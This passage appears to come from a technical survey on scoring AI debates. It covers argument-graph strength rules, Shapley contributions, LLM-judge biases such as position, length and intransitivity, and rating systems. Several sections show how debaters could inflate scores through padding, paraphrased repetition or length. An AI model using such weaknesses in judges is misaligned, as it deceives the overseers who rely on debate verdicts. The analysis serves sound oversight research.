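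Using the main claim alone raises a different problem, because B has no main claim in this tree. We could give B a score of 1 minus a1's strength, so that B wins by 0.6 to 0.4, but this treats a strength of 0.5 as a draw. Under the h-categoriser, a claim can score 0.5 with either one unanswered objection or two refuted ones. Under GRASP, a claim can score above 1, which would give the opponent a negative score. The designer therefore has to choose a winning threshold for each propagation rule.

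### Padding

Suppose A now remarks that the bridge opened in 1932. This has no bearing on safety, so B ignores it, and the h-categoriser gives it a strength of 1. A's mean rises from 0.70 to 0.80, overtaking B's, and A's sum rises from 1.4 to 2.4. The strength of a1 stays at 0.4, since nothing relevant to it has changed. B could reply with an irrelevant remark of its own and retake the lead with a mean of 0.83.

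The effect comes from averaging the strengths, not from the propagation rule, since the h-categoriser satisfies the locality axiom of Misra and colleagues. Anyone who averages strengths, as Bricman and colleagues do in ArgRank, should check for this effect.

We could count only utterances that have a path of links to a1. This would exclude the remark about 1932, but not a paraphrase of a2. If A repeats a2 in other words and both versions attack b1, b1 falls to 0.33 and a1 rises to 0.43. A's mean becomes 0.81 and B's falls to 0.67.

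Himeur and colleagues instead score each argument by its impact, which is how much the main claim's strength would change if we removed the argument. They combine the impacts of each speaker's arguments. One of their requirements, called Dummy, is that adding an unlinked argument should not change the speakers' ranking. The sum and the maximum meet this requirement, but the mean and the median do not.

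However, the mean of impacts has the opposite problem to the mean of strengths. An irrelevant remark has an impact of 0, so it pulls its speaker's mean down. In their example, a speaker with one argument has a mean impact of 0.089 and leads a rival with 0.075. Adding an unlinked argument lowers the speaker's mean to 0.0445, below the rival's. This discourages padding, but it also discourages any useful remark with a below-average impact. Their impacts are also absolute values, so a debater that accidentally ruins its own case can score as highly as one that rescues its own. For AI debate, we need to keep each impact's plus or minus sign.

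### Dividing up the change in the main claim

If the sign is kept, the impact of a single utterance is its leave-one-out contribution. Under the h-categoriser, the strength of a1 is 0.4. It would be 0.333 without a2, 0.5 without b1, and 0.667 without b2. The contributions are therefore +0.067 for a2, −0.1 for b1 and −0.267 for b2. They add up to −0.3, although the strength of a1 has fallen by 0.6, from 1 to 0.4.

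Leave-one-out misses half of the fall because each objection does less damage when the other is present. It measures b1 with b2 present and b2 with b1 present, so it never counts the larger damage either would do alone.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out the result of joint work, solves this by considering every order in which the utterances could have arrived. We start with a1 alone, add the others one at a time, and note how much each changes a1. We then average over all the orders:

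| Order of arrival | Change from a2 | Change from b1 | Change from b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2, b1, b2 | 0 | −0.333 | −0.267 |
| a2, b2, b1 | 0 | −0.100 | −0.500 |
| b1, a2, b2 | +0.167 | −0.500 | −0.267 |
| b1, b2, a2 | +0.067 | −0.500 | −0.167 |
| b2, a2, b1 | 0 | −0.100 | −0.500 |
| b2, b1, a2 | +0.067 | −0.167 | −0.500 |
| **Average** | **+0.050** | **−0.283** | **−0.367** |

The averages add up to −0.6, which is the whole fall.

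Utterance a2 has full strength because nobody has refuted it, but its contribution is only 0.05 because contribution measures how much it helped a1. In half of the orders, a2 comes before b1 and has nothing to refute. In the others, it only halves the strength of b1, which helps a1 less if b2 is already there. A debater who wants a high contribution should therefore use its turn to answer the objection that does the most damage.

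It is harder to accept that b1, which A has refuted, lowers a1's score by more than three quarters as much as b2 does. This happens because b1 is added before a2 in half of the orders, so it lowers the score while still unrefuted. Counting only orders that could really have occurred, in which a2 comes after b1, makes the problem worse. b1 then gets −0.389 and b2 gets −0.311, so B gets more credit for the refuted objection than for the unanswered one.

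A better solution is to divide the damage among the direct attacks only. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) builds on a measure that does this. Utterance a2 stays in place throughout, so b1 always attacks at its reduced strength of 0.5. The fall of 0.6 then divides into 0.217 for b1 and 0.383 for b2. But a2 gets no score of its own, and A's rebuttal is reflected only in b1's smaller share.

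### What each measure guarantees

*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of measuring an utterance's contribution. The first two are leave-one-out and the Shapley value. The third is an "intrinsic" version of leave-one-out, which first deletes any attacks on the utterance and any support for it. Under the h-categoriser, this version gives b1 a contribution of −0.167, the damage it would do if A had not answered it. The fourth is the gradient, which is how fast the main claim's strength changes as we adjust the utterance's base score.

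They test these measures with five propagation rules, including DF-QuAD but not the h-categoriser, on graphs without loops:

| Requirement | Leave-one-out | Intrinsic | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the claim's strength changed, some utterance gets credit or blame | 2 of 5 rules | 2 of 5 rules | yes | 2 of 5 rules |
| Contributions add up to the whole change | no | no | yes | no |
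| An utterance with no path to the claim gets 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The sign agrees with the effect of removing the utterance | yes | no | no | no |
| The contribution predicts the effect of a small change in base score | no | no | no | yes |

None of the four measures gives any credit for the remark about 1932, because it has no path to a1. The measures differ more when a debater has several good arguments. Suppose b1 and b2 both had a strength of 1 and a1 had a base score of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, a1 would fall to 0, and removing either objection would leave it there. Leave-one-out would therefore give B no credit for either objection, while the Shapley value would give each a contribution of −0.25. Kampik and colleagues find a milder version of this problem under the quadratic energy model. When ten equally strong arguments support a claim, each has a Shapley contribution of about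 0.05 but a leave-one-out contribution of only about 0.001.

The Shapley value has a weakness too, which is easy to see with GRASP. The GRASP strength of a1 is 0.5 without b1 and 0.64 with b1 and A's rebuttal. B's failed objection, b1, therefore helped A, and leave-one-out correctly gives it +0.14. The Shapley value gives it −0.14 because it includes orders in which A has not yet rebutted b1. An auditor who wants to know what would have happened if B had never mentioned the design load should use leave-one-out.

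The gradient is more useful for checking the judge's ratings. In the bridge debate under DF-QuAD, with all base scores at 0.5, the gradient is −0.375 for b2, −0.125 for b1 and +0.125 for a2. An error in b2's rating would change the result three times as much as an equal error in b1's or a2's, so we should check b2 first.

### Turning contributions into a comparison

The Shapley contributions add up to +0.05 for A and −0.65 for B, but the sizes of these totals don't measure how well each debater argued. The claim starts at 1, so B can lower it a lot, while A can only reverse some of that drop. If B had made only the objection about the design load and A had refuted it, A would get +0.083 and B would get −0.417, so B's total would still be larger in magnitude even though B lost the only exchange in the debate.

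For a fair comparison, each side needs a claim that the other can attack. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that explain the difference in strength between two arguments. It illustrates them with healthcare and bias detection, but the same idea suits a debate. Suppose B also claims that the bridge's railings are unsafe, and A replies that workers have replaced them. Under the h-categoriser, A's reply lowers the strength of B's claim from 1 to 0.5, and A gets the credit. The difference between A's main claim and B's starts at 0 and ends at 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. A's total contribution to it is now 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and B's is −0.65, so B is still slightly ahead.

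Long debates also make the Shapley value slow to compute. With a main claim and 39 other utterances, there are about 550 billion combinations to score. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating all the arguments of one speaker as a single player. With two debaters, this leaves four combinations: the main claim by itself, with A's other utterances, with B's, and with both. In the original bridge debate, A then gets +0.033 and B gets −0.633.

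These totals differ from the earlier ones because grouping the utterances changes the orders we average over. We have to use the same grouping for both debaters. If we took A's 0.05 from the first calculation and B's −0.633 from the second, the total would be −0.583 instead of −0.6.

### Repetition and unequal numbers of utterances

If B makes the point about the flood twice in different words and A answers neither version, a1 falls from 0.4 to 0.286 under the h-categoriser. The sum, the mean and the main-claim rule all fail to correct for this repetition. The Shapley value fails too, because it can only divide up the change that the propagation rule produces. With each debater as one player, B's contribution grows in size from −0.633 to −0.732.

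One repair is to count only an argument's strongest attacker, a rule that Al Anaissy and colleagues call max-based. The strength of a1 is then 0.5 however often B repeats b2. However, A gains nothing by refuting b1 as long as b2 stands. Merging paraphrases before calculating the strengths avoids this, but someone has to decide which utterances make the same point.

When debaters make different numbers of utterances, the sum favours the one who says more, and the mean can favour the one who says less. B would have raised its mean from 0.75 to 1 by making only the point about the flood. But it would have withheld an objection that hurts A's case by lowering the strength of a1 from 0.5 to 0.4.

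Giving both debaters the same number of turns only partly solves this, because one turn can contain several arguments. Whoever prepares the transcript has to decide where one utterance ends and the next begins, and splitting b2 into two attacks on a1 gives B the same advantage as repeating b2. Treating each debater as one player makes the number of utterances less important, but it doesn't remove this advantage either.

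### Concessions and shared points

Suppose A replies to b2, "True, the test came before the flood." An honest debater should be able to concede this, but the concession is awkward to score. It doesn't attack any other utterance and none attacks it, so the h-categoriser gives it a strength of 1. This raises A's mean to 0.80 and puts A in the lead, even though A has conceded the point that hurts it most.

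Treating the concession as support for b2 creates the opposite problem. Under DF-QuAD with base scores of 0.5, b2 rises to 0.75 and a1 falls from 0.19 to 0.09, so A would have done better to stay silent. One solution is to record that A accepts b2 without adding a new utterance to the tree, so that conceding is no worse for A than staying silent. Demski's scoring goes further and is meant to make conceding better than lying.

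Leave-one-out can score each of several partial concessions as harmful even when together they helped. Suppose B raises four objections about heavy lorries. A first offers to ban lorries and then offers to open the bridge only to cyclists. Either offer answers all four objections, but each also attacks A's original claim that the bridge is safe for all traffic. Under the h-categoriser, the claim has a strength of 0.2 with neither offer, 0.25 with either one, and 0.231 with both. Leave-one-out therefore gives each offer −0.019, although together they contribute +0.031. Naudot and colleagues report the same kind of reversal under the quadratic energy model. To judge A's concessions as a strategy, we should remove both offers at once.

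A point that both sides rely on may not clearly help or hurt either side. Suppose a gauge recorded the height of the June flood. A uses the reading in one argument for reopening the bridge, and B uses it in two arguments against. Kampik and colleagues analyse such a graph, in which the three arguments get all their strength from the shared point. With a base score of 0.5 for both the claim and the shared point, DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.375. Removing the point would raise this to 0.5, so the point seems to hurt A. But making the point certain would also raise it to 0.5, because all three arguments would then have full strength and B's second argument would add nothing to the first.

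It is also unclear who should get the credit for such a point. Himeur and colleagues assign it to whoever said it first, which would penalise A for mentioning an inconvenient fact before B did. They suggest that several speakers could share ownership instead. The method of Naudot and colleagues also allows us to treat the shared points as a third player alongside the two debaters, so that we could see how much of the result came from facts that neither side disputed.

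### A weak side and a skilled debater

We can't tell from any of these rules whether a1 is weak because A argued badly or because the bridge is unsafe. A never answered b2. If a July inspection had found no damage, A missed a good reply. If no such evidence existed, A may have done as well as anyone could. The argument tree is the same in both cases, so no formula applied to it can separate the debater's skill from the merit of their side.

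The game tree contains the missing information. In the earlier example of backward induction, A's best opening was worth 0.5. Suppose A chose the load test instead, worth 0.3, and B's careless reply let A finish at 0.8. We can divide this result exactly:

```
A's result = value of A's side − A's mistakes + B's mistakes
   0.8     =        0.5        −     0.2      +     0.5
```

By this standard, A's high score did not come from good play, since A chose the worse opening and B made an even bigger mistake. A skilled debater with a weak side might make no mistakes and still end with a score of only 0.2.

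This standard assumes a perfect opponent. Against a B who finds the better reply only 20% of the time, the load test was the better opening (0.7 versus 0.58), and choosing it showed skill. We therefore have to specify which opponents we are measuring skill against.

For real debates, we can estimate these values by sampling continuations from one of A's turns, much as Kenton and colleagues do in training. If a reference debater writes alternatives to A's utterance, the average result of those alternatives estimates what a typical debater could achieve from that position. If that average is 0.1 and A's own utterance leads to an average of 0.3, A added 0.2, even though A will probably still lose. Having the debaters swap sides in further debates also adjusts for one side being harder to defend, but it can't measure how well A argued in this debate.

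A developer who wants to train better debaters should reward the 0.2 that A added, while an overseer choosing between answers cares more about the value of A's side. But both numbers depend on the judge. If the judge is biased towards reopening bridges, the sampled estimate of the merit of A's side will include that bias.

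## What the methods assume about the judge's consistency

A formula that combines several judgments assumes that they fit together. DF-QuAD will give a1 a strength to three decimal places even if the judge rated b1 in a generous mood and b2 in a harsh one, and nobody could tell from the result. The methods rely on six conditions, though no method needs all of them. (Two other assumptions are not about the judge. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate concerns the argument, and the assumption that a debater is equally skilled on every question concerns the debater.)

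### The six conditions

Every method needs a repeatable judge, meaning one who gives the same answer to the same question every time, apart from small random errors. In the earlier DF-QuAD table, two judges disagreed only about b2 and put the strength of a1 at 0.77 and 0.09. A single unrepeatable judge could produce both results at different times. Random errors also don't always cancel out. Suppose B has two replies that each leave A at 0.5, and the judge independently scores each at 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Backward induction takes the lower score, which is 0.4 three times out of four, so the average estimate for A's position is 0.45 instead of 0.5.

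A judge is invariant to the order of speakers if swapping the order of the same two cases doesn't change its verdict. A speaks last in the bridge debate, so if the judge adds ten percentage points for having the last word, A wins with 55% when it deserves to lose with 45%. This bias differs from the advantage the honest debater had when it moved second in the experiment with handwritten digits, because there the order also changed what the debaters did.

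Transitivity means that the judge's preferences never run in a circle. A judge who prefers argument b2 to a2, a2 to b1, and b1 to b2 violates it. The winner of a knockout contest would then depend on the order of the matches. b2 wins if a2 and b1 meet first, but a2 wins if b1 and b2 meet first.

On a common scale, a score of 0.8 means the same amount wherever the judge uses it, and differences between scores are meaningful. Suppose one claim faces a single objection with an attack score of 0.8, another faces two objections with scores of 0.45 each, and nobody has answered any of the objections. GRASP gives the claims strengths of 0.56 and 0.53, so the first claim is ahead. A second judge ranks the objections the same way but spreads the scores out more, giving 0.64 to the first objection and 0.2 to each of the others. The claims now have strengths of 0.61 and 0.71, so the second claim is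 ahead.

Locality means the judgment of an utterance or a pair doesn't depend on the rest of the debate. If the judge has already read a2 when rating b1, the judge may lower b1's base score from 0.5 to 0.25 because A has refuted it. DF-QuAD then lowers b1 again for the same refutation, so a1 ends at 0.22 instead of 0.19. The same mistake lowers a1 in GRASP. If the judge halves b1's attack score, a1 ends at 0.58 instead of 0.64, because GRASP gives less credit for answering a weak attack.

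Path independence means that the judge gives the same verdict when the same points are made in a different order. B could have mentioned the flood before the design load, with A's rebuttal on the design load coming straight after. The argument tree and every score we calculate from it would be the same. But a judge with a short memory might have forgotten the flood by the end and found for A.

The table shows which conditions each method needs if its scores are to mean what they are supposed to mean:

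| Method | Repeatable | Speaker order | Transitive | Common scale | Local | Path-independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole debate | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Backward induction | yes | no | no | order only | no | no |
| Average of sampled continuations | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Grounded labelling, h-categoriser | yes | no | no | threshold only | yes | yes |
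| DF-QuAD | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| ArgRank | yes | no | no | for each utterance's links | yes | yes |
| GRASP | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Prover-estimator debate | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| CHAL | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Contests between pairs, with Bradley-Terry | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Methods based on the game tree assume little about the judge's consistency because they measure what this judge will decide. If the judge favours the last speaker, speaking last does improve a debater's chances. Backward induction requires only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best for A, while an average also depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

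Methods based on the argument tree require more of the judge. The simplest ones treat all attacks alike, so the judge needs only a fixed threshold for what counts as an attack. ArgRank compares each link only with others from the same utterance, so only links within an utterance have to share a scale. Speaker order matters less, for example because Misra and colleagues have the judge score every pair in both directions, so a judge who favours one position in the order doesn't favour one debater. These methods also don't need transitivity, since attacks can form a circle without being inconsistent.

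### How models rate debate speeches

Debate Speech Evaluation is the benchmark closest to debate judging. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models rate 631 opening speeches on 76 topics. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and six automatic systems produced the rest, some by joining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5, by how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for the topic.

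To measure agreement, the researchers took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches and replaced one person with a model. Several models agreed with the remaining person about as well as the original partner had, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed better. The researchers also correlated each model's scores with the average of the 15 human ratings. Larger models generally did better on both measures, with a marked improvement at about 7 billion parameters, but OpenAI's o3 did worse than its general ability would suggest.

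The two measures sometimes rank models differently. Llama 3.1 8B did better than the 70B version on the first, weighted kappa, which favours models that use the scale as people do. It did worse on the second, which favours models that put the speeches in the right order. Many of the stronger models get the order roughly right but exaggerate the differences. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the experts' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but gave speeches by the early language model GPT-2 only about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. One reason may be that the human average combines harsh and lenient raters, while Qwen is a single rater.

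This failure of the common scale can change who wins. A debater with one expert speech and one GPT-2 speech averages about 3.7 from the human raters and 2.75 from Qwen. A rival with two middling speeches might average 3.5 from the human raters and 3 from Qwen. The first debater would then win under the human ratings and lose under Qwen's, even though both sets of ratings put all four speeches in the same order.

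The study covers only opening speeches, so it doesn't show how the models would rate rebuttals or respond to a different order of points. The models are also old now. When five of the best judge models rated new speeches by GPT-4.1, all five scored them above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so we can't tell whether GPT-4.1 argues better than the experts or language models give its writing style higher scores.

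### Order, cycles and length

Most other evidence comes from judges that compare answers or summaries, where researchers can easily swap the two texts. Weak judges do badly on this test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers. Swapping the answers failed to reverse the verdict 76.2% of the time for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen 3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

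Some newer models still have a strong position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. DeepSeek V4 Flash was much more balanced, at 68 to 38. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary by 273 to 27, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. The second study is small, but together they suggest that we can't measure a judge's bias on one task and subtract it on another.

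The best judges are more consistent when the order of the texts changes, although a simple test may overstate their consistency. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared eight judges on answers containing advertisements, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear order preference in either of two conditions. Most of the others favoured the second version. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges two identical plain texts, and they declared a tie every time. Order mattered when one text displayed citations and the other didn't. GPT-5.5 was not tested on identical texts, but its rate of choosing the cited text differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two orders. In a debate, one side will often cite a source when the other does not, as a2 does in the bridge debate.

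Intransitive preferences are also common. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures them as the share of all possible groups of three texts in which the judge prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce such a cycle 25% of the time. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the answers that groups of three chatbots gave to a large set of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of the instructions, depending on the chatbots, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%, only slightly below the coin-toss rate. For long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

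Order effects cause some of the cycles. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where swapping changed none of the preferences. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may use different criteria for different pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most frequent when all three chatbots were about equally good, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites a similar finding by other researchers. This is a problem for AI debate, because training debaters against copies of themselves tends to produce evenly matched speeches.

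Random error can't explain all the cycles either. If a judge has one fixed ordering plus random noise, and prefers x to y 70% of the time and y to z 60% of the time, it should prefer x to z at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this rule and found significant violations for every combination of model and dataset. None of the choices were debate verdicts, but one dataset contained moral dilemmas, and a judge with several orderings for moral questions may well have several for arguments.

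The effect of length is harder to study because a longer speech may contain more substance. In their main results, Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots by GPT-4-Turbo's comparisons, then adjusted the comparisons for length. The adjustment raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 85.4% to 96.4%, which suggests that GPT-4-Turbo had been rewarding length. However, the site that collected the votes had already adjusted its ranking for style, so some of the improvement was expected. Kenton and colleagues saw clearer evidence in debate training, where critiques kept getting longer until the researchers capped their length.

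### Scoring texts separately or in pairs

A judge who scores each text separately can't produce cycles, as long as the scores don't change between comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) accordingly found negligible intransitivity when judges scored texts one at a time. But separate scoring depends more on a common scale, and order can also affect how judges use that scale. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had six judges score single texts and varied the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores. Some judges favoured scores near the start of the list, and others favoured scores near the end. When judges had to apply several criteria, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

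*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges in both ways. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about a document, such as a company's annual report. In one conversation of each pair, the assistant makes a single planted mistake, such as contradicting itself or inventing an answer. A judge gets credit only if it chooses the better conversation and names the turn and type of the mistake. The researchers rated 21 judges on 652 pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first.

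On a sample of 100 pairs of conversations, the judges also scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10. This method ranked the judges in a similar order to direct comparison on the same pairs (Spearman correlation 0.809, Kendall 0.660), but about one in six pairs of judges changed places. These figures show which judges are good at which task, but they don't measure how often a judge contradicts itself when the method changes.

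Gemini 3.1 Pro scored good conversations over 4 points higher than flawed ones on average, while the three weakest judges scored them less than 1 point higher. When the gap is that small, a slight shift in how the judge uses the scale can put the flawed conversation ahead. Developers should therefore test a judge on the kind of question it will answer under their scoring method.

When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, it rose from 11th to 3rd place as a judge, and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but a single model wrote both conversations in each pair, so liking its own style wouldn't have helped that model choose between them. Each model may just be better at finding mistakes that it planted. If so, a judge in a debate between different models might notice the errors of a debater from its own model family more easily than the opponent's.

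### A consistent judge can be wrong

A judge who always favours the speech with more words meets all six conditions. The count is the same every time and in any order, "longer than" is transitive, and 14 words are exactly twice as many as 7. The length of one utterance doesn't depend on the others, and rearranging the utterances leaves the totals unchanged. In the bridge debate, this judge picks B by 14 words to 13, for a reason unrelated to the bridge.

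A debate evaluation can be fair without measuring how well the debaters argue. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) argues that debate evaluations are fair however weak the judge is, because the game is symmetric. This is true if the judge ignores speaking order and "fair" means that both debaters face the same rules. But ranking debaters by word count would also be fair in this sense, and it would show only which of them talks most.

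Consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, judges that reasoned step by step before comparing two texts were more accurate but also produced more cycles. *DIAL* (2026) therefore treats the two problems separately. It first estimates and removes the effect of order, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the results closer to what people prefer. This corrects the judge only towards human preferences, and people may also favour the wrong side of a debate.

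### What the remedies repair

Swapping the order of the texts and averaging the two results removes a constant preference for one position. Xu and colleagues found that this reduced cycles by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with choosing the order at random. It slightly increased cycles for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because averaging two opposite verdicts gives a result near 50%, where a tiny error can change the winner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie whenever the two orders disagree. This is safer, but it would produce a great many ties with a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5.

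Swaps are also harder to use in a debate, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the claim it answers. They work when both debaters speak at the same time, as in the experiments of Arnesen and colleagues. Otherwise, a swap requires a second debate with the speaking order reversed, in which the debaters will say different things.

Repeated sampling reduces random error but not systematic error. If a judge chooses the better speech 60% of the time, a majority of nine independent votes will choose it 73% of the time. If the judge instead chooses the worse speech 60% of the time, perhaps because it is longer, the majority will be wrong 73% of the time. Turning off the model's randomness takes less compute and makes the judge look perfectly repeatable, but only because we see the same one of its possible answers every time.

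A panel of judges can correct errors that its members don't share. Sternlicht and colleagues combined three fairly weak judges and improved their correlation with human ratings by about 5 points, but combining the strong judges had no effect. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models tend to make the same mistakes. Most of the judges in *LLMAdBench* also favoured the same position, so a panel of them would keep that bias.

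Majority voting by a panel can also create cycles, even when each judge's ranking is transitive. Suppose one judge ranks the arguments b2, a2, b1 from best to worst, another ranks them a2, b1, b2, and a third ranks them b1, b2, a2. Two of the three judges prefer b2 to a2, two prefer a2 to b1, and two prefer b1 to b2. Averaging the judges' scores avoids the cycle, but only makes sense if the judges share a scale.

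Asking smaller questions helps with path independence, because a judge who reads only two utterances can't be influenced by the order of the others. The GRASP experiments also showed that judges agree more about such questions than about whole debates. But the answers must all be on the same scale, and a judge may need more context than the pair provides. To decide whether "the report records the full design load" attacks b1, for instance, the judge has to know which report A means. An overseer can check for both problems by having the judge score a few pairs twice, once alone and once with the surrounding debate. If the scores differ, someone should reread those pairs before the formula combines their scores with the rest.

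## Comparing debaters over many debates

An overseer choosing between debaters, or a developer checking whether training has improved one, needs evidence from many debates. The usual method records only who won each debate and ignores the individual utterances. The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of debates a debater won. But win rates are hard to compare unless all the debaters have faced the same opponents. A debater who wins 80% of its debates against weak opponents may be worse than one who wins 60% against strong ones. Rating systems adjust for opponents' strength by estimating all the debaters' skills together.

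### How ratings work

The best-known system is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

Equal ratings give each debater a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated debater a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so we could add 500 to everyone's rating without changing them.

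In the original system, ratings change after every match. A's rating moves by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is A's predicted chance of winning, and K is a constant such as 32. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. An unexpected win therefore earns more points than an expected one. The final ratings also depend on the order of the matches. If A and B both start at 1000 and A wins the first debate and B the second, A ends at 998.5 and B at 1001.5. Giving recent results more weight makes sense for a chess player who may have improved, but not for an AI model that hasn't changed.

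The Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula but fits all the results at once, so their order doesn't matter. The fitted ratings are the ones that make the actual results most probable, and they give each debater a predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. The "Elo ratings" in research on AI debate often come from a similar one-time fit.

A debater who has won every debate has no finite Bradley-Terry rating, because a higher rating always fits better. TrueSkill, a later system from Microsoft, avoids this by assuming at the start that everyone is roughly average. It gives each debater an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ, which shrinks as results come in:

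```
P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )
```

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and β measures how much a debater's performance varies from one debate to the next. Suppose β is 4.5, an established debater has μ = 30 and σ = 1, and a newcomer has μ = 25 and σ = 8.3. The established debater has a predicted 68% chance of winning. If the newcomer's μ is still 25 after many debates but σ has fallen to 1, that chance rises to 78%.

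Ratings look precise even when they are based on few debates. Suppose a developer rates four sizes of a language model, with 16 debates for each pair. The highest rating is 1242 and the lowest is 770, which implies that the best version would beat the worst 94% of the time. The medium model outranks the large one, 1066 to 922, which implies that it would win 70% of their debates, or about 11 out of 16. But two equally good models would split 16 debates at least that unevenly about one time in five. The medium and large models' results against the other versions add some information, but the 144-point gap still has a margin of error of roughly 140 points either way.

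### Cycles and specialists

More debates would shrink this error, but they wouldn't help if a single rating per debater can't describe who tends to beat whom. Suppose X beats Y 70% of the time, Y beats Z 70% of the time, and Z beats X 70% of the time. After ten debates per pair at these rates, each debater has won seven against one opponent and three against the other. Since everyone has won half of their debates, Bradley-Terry gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is off by 20 percentage points, no matter how many more debates are held.

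Three debaters can beat each other in a cycle even if the judge's preferences are transitive. For example, Y might rely on invented statistics. X would beat Y by always checking them, Y would beat Z because Z never does, and Z would beat X because its plain speeches are easier to follow than X's technical ones. A developer can spot such a cycle from the win rate for each pair, which is a good reason to publish those rates alongside the ratings.

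Ratings also assume that a debater's skill is constant across questions. Suppose A beats B in 90% of debates about engineering and 10% of debates about law. If the debates are split evenly between the two subjects, A and B have equal ratings. If three quarters are about engineering, A wins 70% overall and leads by 147 points, although neither debater's skill has changed. An overseer who needs help with an engineering question would learn more from a separate rating for engineering.

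### Arguing for and against one's own beliefs

A debater's skill may also depend on whether it believes what it is arguing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that have no agreed answer. In one, a scientist must decide whether to continue her work after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction.

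The researchers first put 300 such questions to four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each question five times and took a model's most frequent answer as its belief. They dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated each other in every pairing, with three turns per side, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged.

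One side of a moral question may be much easier to defend, so in the simultaneous debates, each pair debated every question twice, switching sides the second time. The judge also read each debate twice, with the order of the two debaters' arguments reversed. Averaging the verdicts gave each debater a score from 0 to 1 on each question, and the researchers fitted the ratings to these scores.

In a second format, the debaters took turns, and the researchers ran another debate in which the other model opened. This balanced the advantage of speaking second, which was large for most pairings. It balanced the sides less well, because the opening model chose which side to defend. If two models preferred opposite sides, each defended the same side in both debates.

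In the simultaneous debates, the overall ratings were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. We can check how well these four numbers reproduce the results:

| Pair (first model's chance of winning) | Predicted from ratings | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 80% |
| o3 against GPT-4o | 70% | 69% |
| o3 against Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 61% |
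| Claude Sonnet 4 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-4o | 57% | 56% |
| GPT-4o against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 56% |

The predictions are off by about 4 percentage points at most, so there is no sign of a cycle here.

To rate each role separately, the researchers treated each model as two players, one that argued for its belief and one that argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their beliefs. In the turn-taking debates, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equal in that role, so o3's overall lead came mainly from being better at defending what it didn't believe. GPT-4o did better than Gemini 2.0 Flash when both argued for their beliefs, but it did so badly when it argued against them that its overall rating was slightly lower.

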